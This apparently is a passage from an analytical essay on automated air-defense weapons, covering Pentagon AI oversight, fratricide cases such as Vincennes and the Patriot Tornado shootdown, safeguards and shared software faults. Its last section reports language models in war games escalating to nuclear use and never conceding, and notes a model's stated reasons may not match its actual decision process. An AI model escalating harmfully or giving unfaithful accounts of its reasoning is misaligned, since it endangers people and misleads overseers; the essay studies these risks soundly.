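The requirement to keep testing depends on somebody watching the weapon after it enters service. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project, and four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some projects were at an early stage, and the ten included surveillance and decision aids as well as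 weapons, so the survey is only indirect evidence about air defense, though the Army also failed to monitor a weapon when it did not pass on the warning from Jordan.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. The memorandum calls for AI systems that are reliable and controllable, and for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the new version would prevent friendly fire. The deadline passed in early September. At the end of that month the Pentagon had still not published a new text, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia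 au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian account of reporting by The Washington Post.

An annual review could help, because threats and software change faster than they did in 2012. It would help more if the rules also covered modes that crews can switch on. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine forbids using that mode. Near Karbala, one order took the system from semi-autonomous to fully autonomous operation, and the officer who gave it may have forgotten the system's setting.

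Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text of the September talks in Geneva affirms that the law of war requires human control and judgment, and that 76 states now want to negotiate a treaty. It also reports that the United States and Russia weakened the text. According to Adevărul, one deleted provision would have required a person to verify AI-identified targets before an attack. In the air-defense cases, the value of such a check would have depended on what the person could see. The Patriot crew in Kuwait checked the Tornado by IFF, and the lack of a reply seemed to confirm that it was hostile.

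### Safeguards and their price

Keeping "unidentified" separate from "hostile" would have been the most important safeguard on Vincennes. An automatic weapon would then fire only on positive evidence of an attack, never because nobody had identified the contact as friendly or civilian. An attacker that showed no sign of hostility could therefore get closer. Designers could limit this danger by letting the weapon fire automatically at incoming missiles but not at aircraft that might launch them. That rule would have protected Flight 655 and given Stark a chance to shoot at the Exocets after their launch. However, the ship would have only one late chance to defend itself, and people can still mistake an aircraft for a missile, as Gettysburg's crew did.

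Another safeguard is to fit the criteria to the threat actually present, as the RAF Board wanted. For anti-radiation missiles in Iraq, the best setting might have matched nothing at all. Tighter criteria can also overlook real missiles, and whether they are worth it depends on the base rate. Take software that mislabels 1% of friendly aircraft and catches every missile. Suppose that tightening its criteria cuts the false labels to 0.1% but makes it overlook 5% of missiles:

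| Setting | False labels avoided | Missiles overlooked |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq in 2003: 41,000 sorties, 9 missiles | 369 | 0.45 on average |
| Heavy attack: 1,000 friendly aircraft, 1,000 missiles | 9 | 50 |

If every label led to a shot, the tighter criteria would be better in Iraq unless a miss was more than 820 times as bad as a wrong shot. In the heavy attack, they would be better only if a wrong shot was more than 5.6 times as bad as a miss. No single setting suits both situations, so someone has to change it as conditions change. Doing so requires good intelligence and a way to reach the battery. In Kuwait, the only link to the battery was a slow radio relay.

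A third safeguard is to require evidence from sources that fail for different reasons. The Tornado's classification depended on the missing IFF reply. Its descent added little evidence, since every aircraft landing at Ali Al Salem descended. Speed would have been a better second test if the criteria had required the speed of a supersonic missile, but that test would miss slower anti-radiation missiles. A rule that requires two sources would also prevent a battery with only one, like the battery in Kuwait, from firing.

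Taking less drastic steps before firing can reduce both errors if there is time. A ship can warn the contact, illuminate it with radar or ask another ship to look. A battery that expects an anti-radiation missile can turn off its radar to remove the signal the missile is following. Machines are well suited to such steps because they can take them instantly and undo most of them. But a Patriot battery cannot detect a ballistic missile with its radar off, and some anti-radiation missiles can keep heading for the signal's last known location. Illuminating an aircraft is also risky because the pilot may take it for an attack.

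The last safeguard is a cap on the number of shots, after which the weapon stops until a person authorizes more. A cap of one would not have saved the Tornado, but it might have saved two of the three F-15Es over Kuwait, if the reports about them are right. In Iraq, enemy missiles were so rare that even a strict cap would seldom have limited the defense. Against a large salvo, a strict cap would switch off the defense when it was most needed. A commander could raise the cap when warned of a salvo, but that warning would come from the same intelligence and sensors that might be wrong.

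### Sixty copies of one mistake

A cap on each weapon is not enough if many weapons share a fault. Suppose that sixty units face the same situation, and each has a 1% chance of firing wrongly. If their errors are independent, there will be 0.6 wrong shots on average. If all sixty run the same software and make the same mistake together, with a 1% chance, the average is also 0.6. The outcomes are very different:

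| Wrong shots | Sixty independent units | Sixty copies that err together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 99% |
| One to three | 45.0% | 0% |
| Four to 59 | 0.3% | 0% |
| All 60 | One chance in 10 followed by 119 zeros | 1% |

The copies look safer because nothing goes wrong 99% of the time. But accident reports from the independent units would give the Army many chances to find the faults, while the copies would produce hardly any reports before the day they all fired.

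Testing ten copies of a machine in one scenario can mislead, because it produces the same answer ten times and is no better than testing one copy. Testers learn more by running one copy through ten different scenarios. A second copy is also useless as a check on the first, just as the second battery's report near Karbala added almost nothing if one fault had misled both radars.

Patriot had a fault of this kind in 1991, though it caused the system to miss a threat rather than fire at the wrong target. The software's tracking calculation grew less accurate the longer a battery ran without a restart. On 25 February, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia that had been running for more than 100 hours looked in the wrong place for a Scud. The missile hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans. Two weeks before the attack, Israeli data had revealed a loss of accuracy after eight hours, according to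 Congress's auditors, quoted by The Register. Any battery with the same software and running time would have made the same error, and even an alert crew could not have seen the missile because the radar was not tracking it.

One correction to shared software repairs every copy, and sending it out is much faster than retraining sixty crews. Even so, the Army had already corrected the tracking fault, but the new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day late. An update can also spread a fault. In July 2024, a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, though the crashes did not involve mistaking anything for an attack.

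Human crews share errors too, because they attend the same schools, read the same intelligence and hear each other on the radio, but they differ more than copies of a program do. Carlson on Sides thought the supposed F-14 was harmless while Rogers was preparing to shoot at it, and Alpha Battery held its fire on a false missile track like the one Echo Battery engaged. Designers could get some of this variety by giving units software from different teams, but they would pay for the software twice, and teams that shared a wrong assumption about the enemy could still make the same mistake. A single cap on all sixty units together is simpler, but it needs links between them that the enemy cannot cut.

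### Two defenders, each taking the other for an attacker

The American F-16 pilot who fired at a Patriot radar in 2003 believed he was defending himself. If the battery's crew were tracking him as a threat, they believed they were defending themselves too. If programs controlled both the jet and the battery, the battery's program could misclassify the jet as a threat and point its radar at it. The jet's program could then detect the radar, misclassify it as an enemy's, and launch an anti-radiation missile. The battery's program could then correctly identify the incoming anti-radiation missile and fire.

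Only the first label in this sequence depends on a mistake about the aircraft. Once the jet has fired, each side really is attacking the other, and better identification of missiles would only confirm it. Each program could pass a test on its own, because its designers wanted it to fire at attackers. Testers would have to run the two programs against each other to find the fault.

The pairing also adds the risks together. If a battery wrongly threatens a friendly jet in one meeting out of 10,000, and a jet mistakes a harmless friendly radar for an enemy's equally often, either mistake can start an exchange. At those rates, one such meeting on each of the 41,000 sorties over Iraq would have led to about eight exchanges.

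The real encounter ended after one missile, perhaps partly because soldiers nearby mistook it for mortar fire. Other pilots had the better option of asking AWACS controllers to call the battery off. Two automated weapons would need a similar option, such as a channel separate from both through which either could request a pause. An enemy would try to use that channel to pause the defenses during a real attack, so it would need encryption as good as that of IFF and would fail for some of the same reasons.

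### AI agents in simulated conflicts

Recent experiments have put language models, the technology behind chatbots, in charge of one side of a conflict. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, had three leading models play the heads of rival nuclear powers. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the 21 games, and none ever conceded or withdrew, even when losing. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to back down.

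In the last result, as in the F-16 encounter, a move meant to deter gave the other side a reason to escalate. But the result is weak evidence about air defense. Payne's models were told who their opponent was and chose from a set of escalating moves, while Rogers and the Patriot crews had to work out whether they faced an opponent at all. There were also few games, nobody could die in them, and a scenario written as a nuclear crisis encourages players to treat it as one. An experiment closer to the cases would give the models radar tracks, most of them harmless, and count both the harmless aircraft they fired on and the hostile ones they missed.

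Simulated network defense comes nearer to this. In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025), Sebastián Castro and colleagues tested language models alongside agents trained by trial and error in CAGE 4, a simulated computer network with an intruder and ordinary users. The defenders lose points when the intruder does damage and when ordinary users cannot do their work, so an agent can't score well by blocking everybody. The researchers found strengths and weaknesses in both kinds of agent. The score accounts for the harm from both misses and false alarms, as the threshold formula does, and the people who wrote the simulation chose the weights.

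A program that defends a computer network can reasonably act on fairly weak evidence, unlike an air-defense crew, because it can disconnect a computer and reconnect it later. If it strikes back at the computer that seems to be attacking, its situation is more like the crew's, because that computer may belong to a hospital whose machines the attacker has taken over. Directive 3000.09 excludes cyber capabilities, so such a program does not need the senior review that a new autonomous missile would.

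Learned systems also make it harder to find the fault afterwards. Patriot's criteria were written down, so the RAF Board could tell that they were too broad. A language model has no such list to tighten, and its account of why it acted may not match what produced the decision. Investigators would have to repeat the situation with small changes, such as a different speed or a restored IFF reply, and see which ones altered the result.

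The largest difference from these cases is that an enemy can study an automatic defender and deliberately provoke it. Flight 655 and the Tornado resembled attackers by accident. Gallego's letter raised the possibility that an adversary would use hastily fielded weapons to cause friendly fire or civilian deaths, so that allied governments would stop letting American forces use their bases. The enemy, rather than traffic and weather, would then determine how often harmless aircraft looked hostile, and would probably act when the weapon's supervisors were least able to check.
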